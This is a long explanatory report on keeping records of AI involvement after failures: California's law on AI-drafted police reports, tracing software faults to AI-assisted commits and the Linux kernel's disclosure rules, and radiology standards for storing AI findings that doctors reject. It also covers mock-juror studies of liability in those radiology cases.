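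The association's claim conflicts with EFF's finding, because the same letter lists keeping the first draft among the bill's requirements. The association was almost certainly wrong on that point. In October, after the governor had signed the bill, Fresno's police told KVPR that they were still working with their supplier on how to store the first draft (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*). The department already had the disclosure, the signed statement and the audit trail, so the association was right about much of the rest.

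The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, made the narrower claim that products already included a footer, named the program, kept an audit trail and saved recordings. He did not mention the first draft, so his statement is consistent with EFF's finding.

### What the law requires

SB 524 became section 13663 of the California Penal Code. It has four main requirements for reports that AI writes fully or partly.

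| Requirement | Content | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Names every AI program used and states that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part" | How much the AI wrote |
| Signature | The officer verifies that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true | Whether she remembers those facts |
| First draft | The agency keeps the first version that AI alone produced for as long as it keeps the report | Later drafts, and what the officer told the AI |
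| Audit trail | For the same period, identifies who used the AI and any footage used | Who edited the report, and which version of the AI wrote the draft |

The July version of the bill required the notice on every page, but the final law also allows agencies to put it in the body of the text. The law restricts what suppliers can do with police data and provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. The rule on drafts is sensible because an officer who corrected the AI's mistake might otherwise be accused of changing her story.

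Some of the omissions were deliberate. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California Legislature (2025), would have required agencies to keep every draft. The text printed in the July committee analysis also required a record of anyone who changed a report. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobby group, objected to the cost of keeping drafts and audit trails. It also warned that the notice would make reports look unreliable even when AI had only corrected the grammar, but it later welcomed the narrower law. Without a record of who changed a report, an investigator may be unable to tell the officer's writing from edits a supervisor made before approving it.

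The law also requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but does not require the agency to keep the footage, though other rules may. If the agency deletes the footage before the draft, an investigator can still compare the draft with the report but cannot check either against what people said.

### AI uses outside the law

The law covers AI that drafts a narrative from body-camera or car-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictated report. It does not apply to every use of AI, according to *SB 524* by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder.

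The Narrative Draft Assistant from Caliber Public Safety (2026) seems to fall outside California's rule. It writes a narrative from data the officer has already entered in the report, such as the people, offences and property involved. In August, the company said 34 agencies had enabled the tool.

The law probably has a bigger gap for ordinary chatbots. *Your officers are already using AI for reports* (Dowd, 2026), a retired police chief's advice to supervisors, mentions officers who use general AI platforms to organise notes, correct grammar or structure complex reports. If an officer types her notes into a chatbot and copies the result, the law does not appear to require a notice or a saved draft, even though the chatbot may have changed the meaning. The law would not cover a search like the one in the West Midlands either.

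The law also applies only to state and local agencies. Police1 reports that a federal judge in Chicago questioned agents' credibility after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report. Because they were federal agents, the California rule would not have covered them even if they had worked in Los Angeles.

### Comparing the first draft with the final report

Suppose an officer questions a man called Cole about a fight. These two invented sentences come from the AI's draft and the report she signed:

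- **First draft:** "I asked Cole whether he had pushed the man, and he said yes."
- **Final report:** "I asked Cole whether he had pushed the man, and he said yes and clenched his fists."

The comparison shows that the admission was already in the AI's draft, that the officer left it in, and that someone added the detail about the fists afterwards. Eight months later, Cole's lawyer plays the recording. Cole says "yeah" while the officer is still speaking, so he may only have meant that he was listening. EFF had warned that AI might misread a "yeah" in this way. The court might otherwise suspect the officer of inventing an admission, but the first draft lets it see that the wording probably came from the software.

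The source of the claim that Cole admitted the push is uncertain, because the officer may have included it in her notes to Draft One. The software works those notes into the draft, but Axon does not store them. The log records only whether she supplied any.

The comparison also cannot show whether she would have remembered an admission without the draft. The two texts would be the same whether she heard a clear "yes" at the time, had no firm memory and trusted the draft, or signed without reading the sentence. Asking her eight months later is unlikely to settle which happened, because people in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues often mistook a chatbot's ideas for their own after a week.

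Omissions are even harder to detect. If Cole said that the other man swung first, and neither the draft nor the report mentions it, comparing the two won't reveal the omission, so someone has to check the recording.

The US Justice Department's COPS Office reports that police users value AI transcription partly because it captures speech that an officer did not notice or does not remember. This could make reports more accurate, but the officer would then be signing Axon's standard statement, which describes the report as her recollection, even though it includes speech she does not recall.

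According to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*, the American Civil Liberties Union wants a record of an officer's memories before the AI's account contaminates them. In a later article, the ACLU called this problem "not even theoretically solvable". That seems too pessimistic. An officer could preserve what she remembers by writing a few sentences before she sees the draft, much as participants in an experiment on advice give a first answer before they see the advice. The draft might still change her memory later, but a court could compare her testimony with what she wrote first.

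Draft One already collects something similar, since officers can enter notes before the draft appears, but Axon discards those notes. They would be the best available evidence of what the officer knew before she read the draft, although the AI's suggestions may shape them.

Saved drafts may be more useful together than individually. Atstupenas warns that officers may check their first few AI reports carefully and then, after dozens of accurate ones, stop reading closely. A department that keeps its drafts could measure whether officers make fewer changes over time. Fewer changes might also mean the drafts had improved, so the department would need to check a sample against the recordings.

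### What changed in 2026

Draft One can now keep the AI's draft. Axon's guide, revised in May 2026, presents this as a response to new legislation. It still announces the feature as a release planned for December 2025, so the exact date is uncertain. EFF had predicted that Draft One could not comply with SB 524. That is no longer true, but compliance depends on how each department sets it up:

- The setting is off by default, which Axon explains as giving departments time to update their policies first.
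- The software saves only the unedited draft. The guide does not make clear which version it saves if the officer asks for a shorter one before accepting it.
- A department can have drafts deleted along with the footage. Axon advises against this where reports must last longer than the footage, as a California department could otherwise break the law.
- If a department redacts a narrative while partly sealing an incident, the system deletes the whole draft unless someone has downloaded a copy.

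Axon offers the feature only in the United States, so the Australian police who found the false threat could not have used it to keep the draft. The guide also describes a report that lists Draft One use across a whole department. EFF had not found such a report in 2025.

There is little public evidence of how well California's roughly 600 police agencies are complying with the rule. In December 2025, San Diego's police department told officers not to use generative AI to write reports, but according to La Nación's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*, this applied only to tools the department had not approved. In July 2026, the department asked suppliers for information about AI report-writing tools. Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles police have a $235 million deal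 with Axon that includes drafting reports from body-camera audio.

Few other states have comparable laws. In July, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* counted "at least two", California and Utah, both of which require disclosure.

### The Arizona orders

No court appears to have relied on a retained first draft yet. The closest cases come from Maricopa County, Arizona, where court commissioner Daniel Fenzel objected to reports that disclosed the use of AI but not how much it had contributed.

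The first case followed an arrest for drunk driving on 29 October 2026. The trooper's report ended with a notice that Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, had assisted and that all the facts came from the officer's account. Fenzel wrote in his order, quoted in ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026), that this account "was not included" and that he could not tell whether AI had written the allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause, the grounds needed to hold the suspect, and released him. Pereira and Watts add in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that the case could still go ahead, and prosecutors later charged the suspect.

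The second case involved a Draft One report from Gilbert police. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, Fenzel rejected the most serious charge because the facts in the report did not support it. He found probable cause for the other charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county's superior court who had raised the issue.

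These orders partly support the police lobby's fear that a notice would count against officers. They also suggest that a notice alone can raise more questions for a court than it resolves. The county attorney's office had drafted a longer notice, in which the officer declares that AI helped only with things like grammar, organisation and clarity, and that she supplied all the facts. An officer who had used Draft One in the usual way could not honestly sign it, because the software would have taken many of the facts from the recording.

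In the Gilbert case, a saved first draft would have shown Fenzel which words the officer had changed. In the drunk-driving case, Fenzel also wanted the trooper's original account, which California's law does not require police to keep.

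## Software faults traced back to AI-assisted code changes

Most programming teams use version control, which is software that stores each change to their code with its author and date. When a fault comes to light years later, an investigator can often trace it to the change that introduced it. Some changes also carry a label showing that an AI tool helped write them.

A commit is a saved set of changes to code. Its author describes the changes in a message that may end with trailers, which are labelled lines such as "Reviewed-by" followed by a name. A file's line history shows which commit last changed each line.

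AI influence is easier to trace in software for other reasons too. When an AI tool writes code and a programmer saves it unchanged, the advice and the action are the same text, so nobody has to match a chat log to a work order. Commits normally last as long as the project, whereas an AI assistant's log entries may expire within months. But a programmer who reads a chatbot's answer and types her own version leaves no more trace of the AI's influence in the code than the water company's engineer left in the maintenance file.

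### From the repair to the earlier change

In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) described how to automatically find the commit that caused a fault. The method, known as SZZ after their initials, starts from the repair, because the repair shows where the fault was.

1. Find the commit that repaired the fault, usually from a bug report's number in its message.
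2. List the lines that the repair changed or deleted.
3. In the version just before the repair, look up the commit that last changed each of those lines.
4. Discard any commit made after someone reported the fault, unless there is other evidence against it, such as a link to a different bug.

To look for AI involvement, an investigator adds a fifth step and checks the remaining commits for an AI label.

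Suppose the water company has its own program for planning pump inspections. On 20 April 2026 an engineer reports that it has never scheduled an inspection for a pump installed a year earlier. On 5 May a programmer repairs the program by changing two lines. Just before the repair, their line history looks like this:

| Line | Code | Commit that last changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | `return False` (a pump with no inspection date is not due) | 4f2a, 14 March 2025 |
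| 35 | `log("Pump skipped")` | 9b7c, 28 April 2026 |

Commit 9b7c came after the engineer's report, so it cannot have caused the fault she reported. That leaves 4f2a, which has this invented message:

```
Stop planner crashing on new pumps

New pumps have no inspection date. Treat them as not due.

Co-authored-by: ExampleAI
```

The investigator now knows that the change was meant to stop a crash, that it left new pumps without inspections, and that an AI tool was involved. She also has the name of a programmer to ask. She does not know whether the programmer or the tool decided to treat new pumps as not due for inspection.

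The first step often fails. Śliwerski and colleagues tried the method on two large projects and could link only 47% of repaired bugs to a commit in Eclipse, a programming tool, and 55% in Mozilla, the browser software. In one Eclipse commit message, the developer apparently mistyped a digit of the bug's number, so the message pointed to an unrelated report.

### What the labels record

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written code on GitHub, found traces of 29 AI coding tools in account names, author names, email addresses and "Co-authored-by" trailers. A "Co-authored-by" trailer lists the tool as a second author of the whole commit, so it cannot show which lines the tool wrote. It also does not include the prompt.

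Settings determine whether the trailer appears. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code users can replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor users can turn its trailer off. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its code editor in three consecutive releases. A study that counts Copilot trailers over those months could therefore find a rise or fall caused by the setting rather than by a change in how much people used the tool.

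Newer formats label individual lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace*, a published specification that other companies can build into their tools, classes code as human, AI, mixed or unknown. According to Morph's *Agent Trace*, a software vendor's explanation of the format, a record can also identify the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. The prompt is then available only as long as that conversation remains accessible.

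Cursor lets each toolmaker decide where to store the records. One tool that follows the specification, agent-trace CLI, keeps them by default in a folder on the programmer's computer and puts nothing in the project's files. Unless she shares them, they could disappear when she changes jobs and the company wipes her laptop. A similar tool, agentdiff, writes its records into the project and signs them so that people can detect tampering.

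| Label | What it records about AI | Where it is stored | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Co-authored-by" trailer | The tool | Commit message | No |
| Linux kernel's first rule | The tool and model version | Commit message | No |
| Linux kernel's rule after July 2026 | That the contributor used a language model | Commit message | No |
| Agent Trace | Line numbers, type of author, model | The toolmaker decides | A link to the conversation |
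| agentdiff | Line numbers, tool, model | The project's files | An excerpt |

Even the two line-level formats may not preserve enough to explain a fault. A prompt excerpt might leave out the programmer's instruction about new pumps, the part the water company's investigator would most want to read.

### How the Linux kernel dropped its label

In early 2026, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, introduced an "Assisted-by" trailer for changes made with AI help. The original rule was to give the name of the tool and the version of the model.

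In July, a patch by Brauner (2026), *coding-assistants*, shortened the Linux kernel's attribution tag for AI assistance to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Brauner argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. By September, the kernel document containing the rule, *AI Coding Assistants*, used the shorter form.

The model's name is more useful for tracing faults than Brauner suggests. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities and found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects. It suggests that the projects got this code from the same models. If one model often makes a particular mistake, a maintainer who knows which commits it contributed to can check those first, instead of having to check every commit labelled "LLM".

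In a reply to the patch on the developers' mailing list, Ryabitsev (2026) suggested recording how people had used the model, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". An investigator could then have seen whether the model had written the faulty code or only its tests. The September document did not include the idea.

In October the Linux kernel developers decided to drop the trailer that disclosed AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the trailer. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the disclosure rule, and others didn't disclose their use, partly because they feared a backlash.

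Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that contributors should understand their code, whatever tools they used. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, thought the project still needed clear expectations about AI even if some people ignored them. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had earlier defended the trailer, now supported removing it.

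Under the Linux kernel's current document, contributors are no longer asked to add the trailer. A human must still review AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it and add a "Signed-off-by" line, which AI tools may not add. When an AI assistant repairs a bug, the commit must also have a "Fixes" trailer naming the commit that introduced the bug. An investigator can use the "Fixes" trailer to trace the repair to that earlier commit without relying on SZZ, but the earlier commit may contain nothing about AI.

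Participants at the meeting where the trailer was dropped suggested that contributors use the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes, to explain how they made a patch. This explanation can be much fuller than a one-line label. But a cover letter is not normally part of the commit, so an investigator would have to find it in the mailing-list archive.

### Vulnerabilities linked to AI tools

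Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is the best-known public attempt to trace software faults to AI-written code. It looks for security flaws described in public advisories.

The Vibe Security Radar starts from the commit that repaired a flaw and uses a form of the SZZ algorithm to find the commits that may have introduced it. It then checks those commits for traces of 40 AI coding tools. If it finds any, a language model examines the repair to identify the flaw, then judges whether the commit with the AI trace caused it. This step removes commits that merely touched the same file. The researchers warn that the model may misjudge borderline cases, and they give no error rate.

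The Radar's latest figures cover 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. It had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated critical or high. *Vibe Coding* (2026), published in the Italian magazine Panorama after mid-July, still gave the same totals and dates, so the Radar's public count may not have included the summer's vulnerabilities.

The Radar linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, but it could trace a repair for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories, or about 11,200. The AI-linked share is therefore better measured as about 0.7% of the traceable advisories than as about 0.2% of the full set, and the 0.7% still leaves out any AI-written code without a label.

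Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reported that the Radar's monthly count of vulnerabilities in code labelled as AI-written rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The amount of labelled code was also growing. In the commits that Horikawa and colleagues tested, the share labelled as Claude Code's rose from 0.3% to 10.8% in about a year. That growth would raise the Radar's count even if the code was as safe as before, so the higher count does not show that AI-written code was becoming less safe.

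The count also depends heavily on which tools leave labels. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Radar's researchers, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code always leaves a signature, while Copilot's suggestions inside the editor leave none. Users can change Claude Code's signature, but the difference probably helps explain why Claude Code accounted for eight of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on the Radar's list. The list is therefore not good evidence that Claude Code writes less secure code than Copilot.

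Five of those ten vulnerabilities were in one program, OpenClaw. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026), Zhao said OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but that most traces of AI use were gone. His team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 cases. He described the Radar's total, then 74, as a lower bound, and said the remaining advisories were not necessarily about human-written code.

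### Estimating what the labels miss

Missing labels would matter less if researchers could recognise AI-written code without them. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They removed the labels and trained software to tell AI commits from human ones. According to the original labels, AI tools had written about 6% of the commits in the test. When the best detector flagged a commit as AI-written, it was right at most a third of the time.

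The detectors mostly relied on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one, so a programmer who shortened the message would remove much of the evidence. The test may also have been easier than real investigations, because people who hide their use of AI may edit its work more thoroughly than people who leave it labeled.

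Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over AI use that could not be settled from the record. A contributor submitted a change to an open-source media player that touched 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no AI label. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor reported using AI only for autocompletion.

Another approach is to estimate the total by scaling up from the labelled cases. Suppose a company's programmers have made 10,000 commits with AI help and labelled 4,000 of them, or 40%. Investigators find that 50 of the labelled commits introduced a vulnerability. Dividing 50 by 0.4 gives an estimate of 125 such commits in all, which is reliable only if the unlabelled commits introduced vulnerabilities at the same rate as the labelled ones.

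| Failure rate of the 6,000 unlabelled commits | Vulnerabilities in them | Total with the 50 labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the labelled rate | 25 | 75 |
| The same rate | 75 | 125 |
| Twice the labelled rate | 150 | 200 |

Unlabelled AI code could be either less or more prone to faults than labelled AI code. It may include many short suggestions that a programmer accepted one line at a time, and small changes tend to cause fewer problems. In Eclipse, Śliwerski and colleagues found that changes which later needed a repair touched about three times as many files as other changes. But Torvalds argued in January that people who submit careless AI-generated code do not label it. If he is right, the unlabelled commits could be worse.

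The share of AI-assisted commits that are labelled is usually unknown too. In the kernel, about 10% of all changes had a label. If programmers used AI for 20% of changes, they labelled about half of those, and an investigator should roughly double the number of labelled faults to estimate the total. If they used AI for 90% of changes, she should multiply by about nine. The maintainer's guess of 90% is not an estimate of the share of changes, because it was about contributors, who may not use a language model for every change.

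Zhao's team confirmed 74 AI-linked vulnerabilities, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that he estimates the real number was between 400 and 700. That is plausible, but it is a guess about code that nobody has labelled, and the confirmed cases are much better evidence.

### When the line history points to the wrong commit

Missing labels can only make the count too low, but errors in the line history can also make it too high, so even the Radar's count of 78 is not strictly a minimum.

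Suppose that in January 2026, before anyone noticed the fault in the inspection program, a colleague moved the faulty function to another file without changing how it worked. A simple line history would show the colleague's commit as the last to change line 21. If that commit had no AI label, the investigator would wrongly conclude that AI was not involved. An investigator could just as easily blame an AI tool for a faulty line that a person wrote in 2019 and the tool only moved in 2026.

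The second mistake could be quite common, because *AI Code in the Wild* found that programmers use AI particularly often for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). But that finding depends on recognising AI-written code from its content, and the results from Horikawa and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about such methods.

Some tools can follow code when it moves. Agent Trace records can include a fingerprint calculated from the code's text, which Morph says helps match the code in its new place. The fingerprint would presumably no longer match if someone also edited the text. The Radar's language model may catch some tracing errors when it judges whether a commit caused the flaw, but the researchers say it does not eliminate them.

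SZZ also works poorly when a fault comes from missing code. If a programmer forgets to check a password, the repair may only add new lines, leaving no old lines to look up. In one of the OpenClaw flaws on the Radar's list, the program similarly failed to check where a file link led. An investigator can look at the neighbouring lines, but then has to judge which earlier commit should have included the check. Some faults have no such commit, because the code was correct until something outside the program changed.

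### The tool's suggestion and the reviewer's approval

An investigator who has the right commit and an accurate label still knows only that an AI tool contributed to a change that a person saved. The programmer may have rewritten half of the AI's code before saving it. Agent Trace has the label "mixed" for such code, but it covers both human edits to AI output and AI edits to human code, so it would not show who wrote a particular line, such as `return False`.

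Several people often handle the code before it reaches users. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of Claude Code's accepted contributions had undergone further changes, including bug fixes. Some projects then combine all the commits in a contribution into one. If the combined commit keeps the "Co-authored-by" label, the label also covers code that people wrote or corrected. If the label is lost, the main history no longer shows the AI's part.

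Approval leaves a clearer record than editing does. A "Signed-off-by" line in the Linux kernel identifies a person who has accepted responsibility for the code, but it doesn't show how carefully that person read it, which can matter as much as who wrote it. *AI Code in the Wild* found that faults introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files when people reviewed the code superficially. The time between proposal and approval and the reviewers' comments can give a project some evidence of how careful a review was, although a careful reviewer may have nothing to say.

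The label also doesn't show whether the tool influenced the decision. The programmer at the water company wanted to stop a crash, and she could easily have made the mistake of treating new pumps as "not due" without help. The commit message would be the same whether she asked for exactly that or asked only how to stop the crash and the tool suggested skipping the pumps. The conversation, if it survives, may show which happened. If she asked for the change, the tool only carried out her decision, but if the tool suggested it, the case that the advice made a difference is much stronger.

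## Radiology and the legal risk of keeping an AI finding the doctor rejected

In the software cases, the AI's advice remained in the code because programmers had accepted it. In radiology, an investigator may most need to see advice that a doctor rejected, and the patient's file has no obvious place to record it.

In a hypothetical case, software that checks chest scans marks a 9-millimetre spot in a man's right lung as a possible tumour. The radiologist takes it for a blood vessel and reports that the man's lungs are clear. Three years later the man has lung cancer in the same place and sues.

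The hospital probably still has the scan and the report, but at least four different sequences of events could have led to a report of clear lungs.

| What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The software marked nothing | The stored AI result for that scan |
| The software marked the spot, but the result never reached the radiologist's screen | The stored result, and a display log with no entry for it |
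| The result reached her screen, but she ignored it | A display log entry, and no verdict on the spot |
| She examined the spot and disagreed | A recorded rejection, with her name and the time |

The differences matter for the patient's claim and for preventing another missed cancer. If the AI result never reached the radiologist, the hospital needs to fix its systems. If she examined the spot and misjudged it, her mistake may or may not have been negligent.

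### How an image archive can store the rejection

Hospitals store scans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which can also hold AI findings. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) writes instructions, called profiles, for making hospital systems work together. Under its *AI Results* profile, the archive keeps the AI's findings in the same study as the scan.

The type of DICOM file affects how precisely a radiologist's disagreement can be recorded. In a structured report, each finding can have its own identification number. Some AI products instead send a screenshot or a PDF, which the radiologist can only accept or reject as a whole. If a screenshot shows three marks and she disagrees with one, the record cannot show which one she disagreed with.

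A newer profile, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), adds the doctor's verdict. It works like this:

1. The radiologist accepts, modifies or rejects a finding, or records that she cannot assess it. She can also add findings that the AI missed.
2. Her software writes an assessment record that refers to each finding and gives its status.
3. The software saves a new version of the AI's results, normally containing only the findings she accepted, modified or added. If she rejected everything, there is no new version.
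4. It sends the archive a rejection note for the original results, and the archive hides them from ordinary searches.

The archive does not delete the original, and staff with special access, such as quality reviewers, can still retrieve it. In simplified form, the record for the invented case might look like this:

```
ORIGINAL AI RESULT (hidden)
Finding:        F-1, possible tumour, right lung, 9 mm
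Software:       ExampleLung, version 3.2

ASSESSMENT RECORD
Refers to:      F-1
Status:         Rejected
Basis:          Single human assessment
Verified by:    Dr A. Example, 12 March 2026, 10:42

REJECTION NOTE
Refers to:      the original AI result
Title:          Rejected for Quality Reasons
Modifier:       Assessment Process Outcome
```

This is much better evidence than the report alone, but an investigator would have to read it carefully.

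A hospital can have software compare the AI's findings with the finished report and mark any that the radiologist left out as "Rejected". The "Basis" line, which is easy to overlook, is then "Single Report Concordance", and "Rejected" is not evidence that the radiologist saw the spot.

The status "accepted" can also mislead, because when a hospital uses the profile to monitor an AI product, staff document the errors and every other finding can automatically count as accepted. In ordinary reporting, radiologists do not have to give every finding a status, so a finding they ignored may have none.

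The profile has no code for why a radiologist rejected a finding, so the radiologist's belief that the spot was a blood vessel would be recorded only if she wrote it down. IHE has considered recording how serious a rejection is, but for now a finding is either rejected or not. The software version may also be missing, because IHE requires hospitals to copy it from the AI's output but allows a blank if the output did not include it.

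Evidence that the finding reached her screen would be in a separate audit log. IHE strongly recommends this log but does not require it.

Hiding rejected findings also affects later care. A radiologist who compares next year's scan with this one will normally see only the findings that the first radiologist confirmed. Most rejected findings are probably false alarms, and hiding them prevents doctors from acting on them by accident. In the invented case, however, the old mark might have led someone to look at the spot again while the cancer was still small.

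Both profiles are unfinished. IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain* page lists them as in trial implementation, meaning manufacturers can build and test them but IHE may still change them. IHE intends to move the verdict codes into the DICOM standard before it finalises the newer profile, so an investigator may later have to interpret codes from a superseded version.

### How a patient record can label AI data

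The doctor who ordered the scan usually reads the report in a general patient record. The standards organisation HL7 maintains FHIR, the common format for exchanging such records. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes two ways to record that AI was involved.

The code AIAST, which stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", is a label showing that AI produced or changed at least part of a record. It goes in a security field at the top of the record, but a system can also label a single entry, such as the conclusion of a diagnostic report. The label does not identify the AI or show whether a doctor checked the result.

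The other is a provenance record, which can identify the AI system and its version, the prompt, the patient data the AI received, and the person who checked the output. HL7 requires the label but leaves the provenance record optional. An earlier draft let developers choose either, but HL7 made the label compulsory after a ballot. It also added a way to record how certain the AI was. This could matter in court because a doctor can more easily defend rejecting a finding that the software rated as doubtful.

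If a hospital learned that a model was faulty, it could use provenance records to find everything the model had produced, much as the health service listed patients who might have had wrong heart-risk scores. But HL7 warns that this search works only where someone recorded provenance, because the label does not name the model.

Neither method works well for a rejected finding. If the radiologist dismisses the spot and writes the report herself, the report may have no label, because the AI arguably contributed nothing to it. If she adds the label anyway, readers will probably assume the AI helped her write the report, when she had rejected its finding.

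In one of HL7's examples, an AI system analyses a patient's laboratory results before an appointment, the doctor discusses the analysis with the patient, and the practice then keeps only the final report. The provenance record identifies the model, its version, its settings and the data it used, so an investigator could establish what the AI had received but not what it had concluded. HL7 does not present the example as an endorsement of using AI in appointments, but the example shows that a practice could follow the guide and still discard the AI's advice.

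| Question | IHE's newer profile | HL7's draft guide |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI find? | The original finding, hidden after rejection | Only if the hospital stores the finding as a record |
| Which version was it? | Recorded if the AI supplied it | In the optional provenance record |
| Did the doctor reject it? | A status code | The examples cover checking output, not rejecting it |
| Did it reach her screen? | A separate log, which IHE recommends | A separate log, which the guide does not define |

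The HL7 guide is also a draft. HL7 labels the current text version 1.0.0 but marks it as not an authorised publication. Contributors were still working through ballot comments, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), notes from an August meeting hosted by a software company.

At that meeting Malte Sussdorff, a software engineer, said his version was already in use at two German practices with about ten doctors. His system turns speech into text, removes identifying details and has a language model suggest entries for the patient's record. After the doctor approves an entry, the system saves it with its provenance, so a rejected suggestion presumably leaves no such record.

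Sussdorff's team also saves the transcript separately, with its own provenance, because HL7's guide does not cover chains of AI systems. A radiology department would have the same problem if one system marked the scans and another drafted the reports.

### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

Even when the standards are complete, a hospital may not want the record. Bernstein and colleagues tested one reason in a randomised study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

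Study participants acted as jurors in a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The researchers varied whether an AI system had caught it or missed it too, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

- When the AI had caught the abnormality, jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable than when the AI had also missed it.
- Bernstein told Brown University that missing something AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.
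- Jurors judged the radiologist less severely for disagreeing with the AI if they knew its error rates, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported.

The software's error rates should affect how jurors judge a radiologist who rejected its finding. Suppose the software checks 1,000 scans, 10 of which show early cancer. It marks 8 of those 10 and also marks 72 healthy scans. Only 8 of its 80 marks, or 10%, are right, so a radiologist who knew nothing else about a marked spot would be right to doubt it. Jurors in a malpractice case hear about one patient, whose mark turned out to be right. If they don't hear about the other 79 marks, they can easily overestimate how strong a warning it was.

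The same information could hurt a doctor who rejected a finding from more accurate software. If 70 of the 80 marks were right, she would need a good reason for dismissing one.

The researchers reused the same hypothetical case in 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This time the AI always flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and the researchers varied how many times she read the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reported that 75% of mock jurors thought she was at fault if she had read it only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had read it twice.

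These studies are reasonable evidence that the AI's finding affects how people assign blame, but weak evidence of how a real case would end. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict real-world outcomes. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, many claims settle before trial, and in many countries judges decide cases without a jury.

Neither study tested what happens when a hospital deletes the AI's finding. Jurors who hear that a radiologist worked without AI may react differently from those who hear that she used it and the hospital no longer has the result.

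### The argument for deleting rejected findings

A hospital's lawyer might reason that most rejected AI findings are false alarms nobody will ever ask about, and that the few that turn out to be right are the most likely to reach a court. By then, a stored finding may show that the hospital's own software had detected a cancer the doctor missed. On this view, keeping rejected findings costs money and mostly helps people who sue.

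This argument is serious, and organisations do think this way. Axon's product manager mentioned "disclosure headaches" when explaining why the company's software did not store the first drafts of police reports.

It also has some merit from the doctor's side. Radiology Business reports a concern that such biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. If a radiologist knows that the hospital will keep every rejection under her name, she may accept doubtful findings to protect herself and send healthy patients for further scans or biopsies. But a visible record could also make radiologists rely on AI less, as workers did in *Barriers to AI Adoption* when an evaluator could see how much they used it. Nobody seems to have tested which effect would be stronger among radiologists.

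### Why deletion may not protect the hospital

If the software marked nothing, or marked a different spot, a stored AI result can clear the doctor by showing that she did not ignore a correct warning. Without that result, the patient's lawyer can suggest that the software must have caught the cancer. The follow-up study also implies that a radiologist who read the scan twice would benefit from proving it, which requires a time-stamped record of both readings.

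Deleting rejected findings would also destroy the evidence that made jurors more lenient. IHE suggests calculating how often the software is right from the radiologists' verdicts:

share of findings that were right = (accepted + modified) / (accepted + modified + rejected)

Suppose radiologists judged all 80 marks in the earlier example correctly, accepting 8 and rejecting 72. The formula gives 8/80, or 10%. If the hospital had deleted the rejected findings, the formula would give 8/8, or 100%. The software would then appear never to be wrong, which would make a doctor who had disagreed with it look reckless.

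The formula measures agreement with radiologists, so it counts a finding as a false alarm even if the radiologist was wrong to reject it. If she had rejected one of the 8 real cancers, the result would be 7/80, or about 9%. To correct the result, the hospital would have to compare rejected findings with later diagnoses, which it can do only if it kept the findings.

Deleting the finding may not keep it out of court, because the scan remains. If the provider still had the old version of the software, the patient's expert could run it on the scan and show the jury what it marked. The hospital would then face the AI's finding with no record that its radiologist had considered it. A result from a newer version would be weaker evidence, since that version might mark a spot the old one missed.

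Selective deletion can also fail to hide a disagreement. If a hospital keeps AI results only when the radiologist agreed with them, a missing result is a sign that she disagreed.

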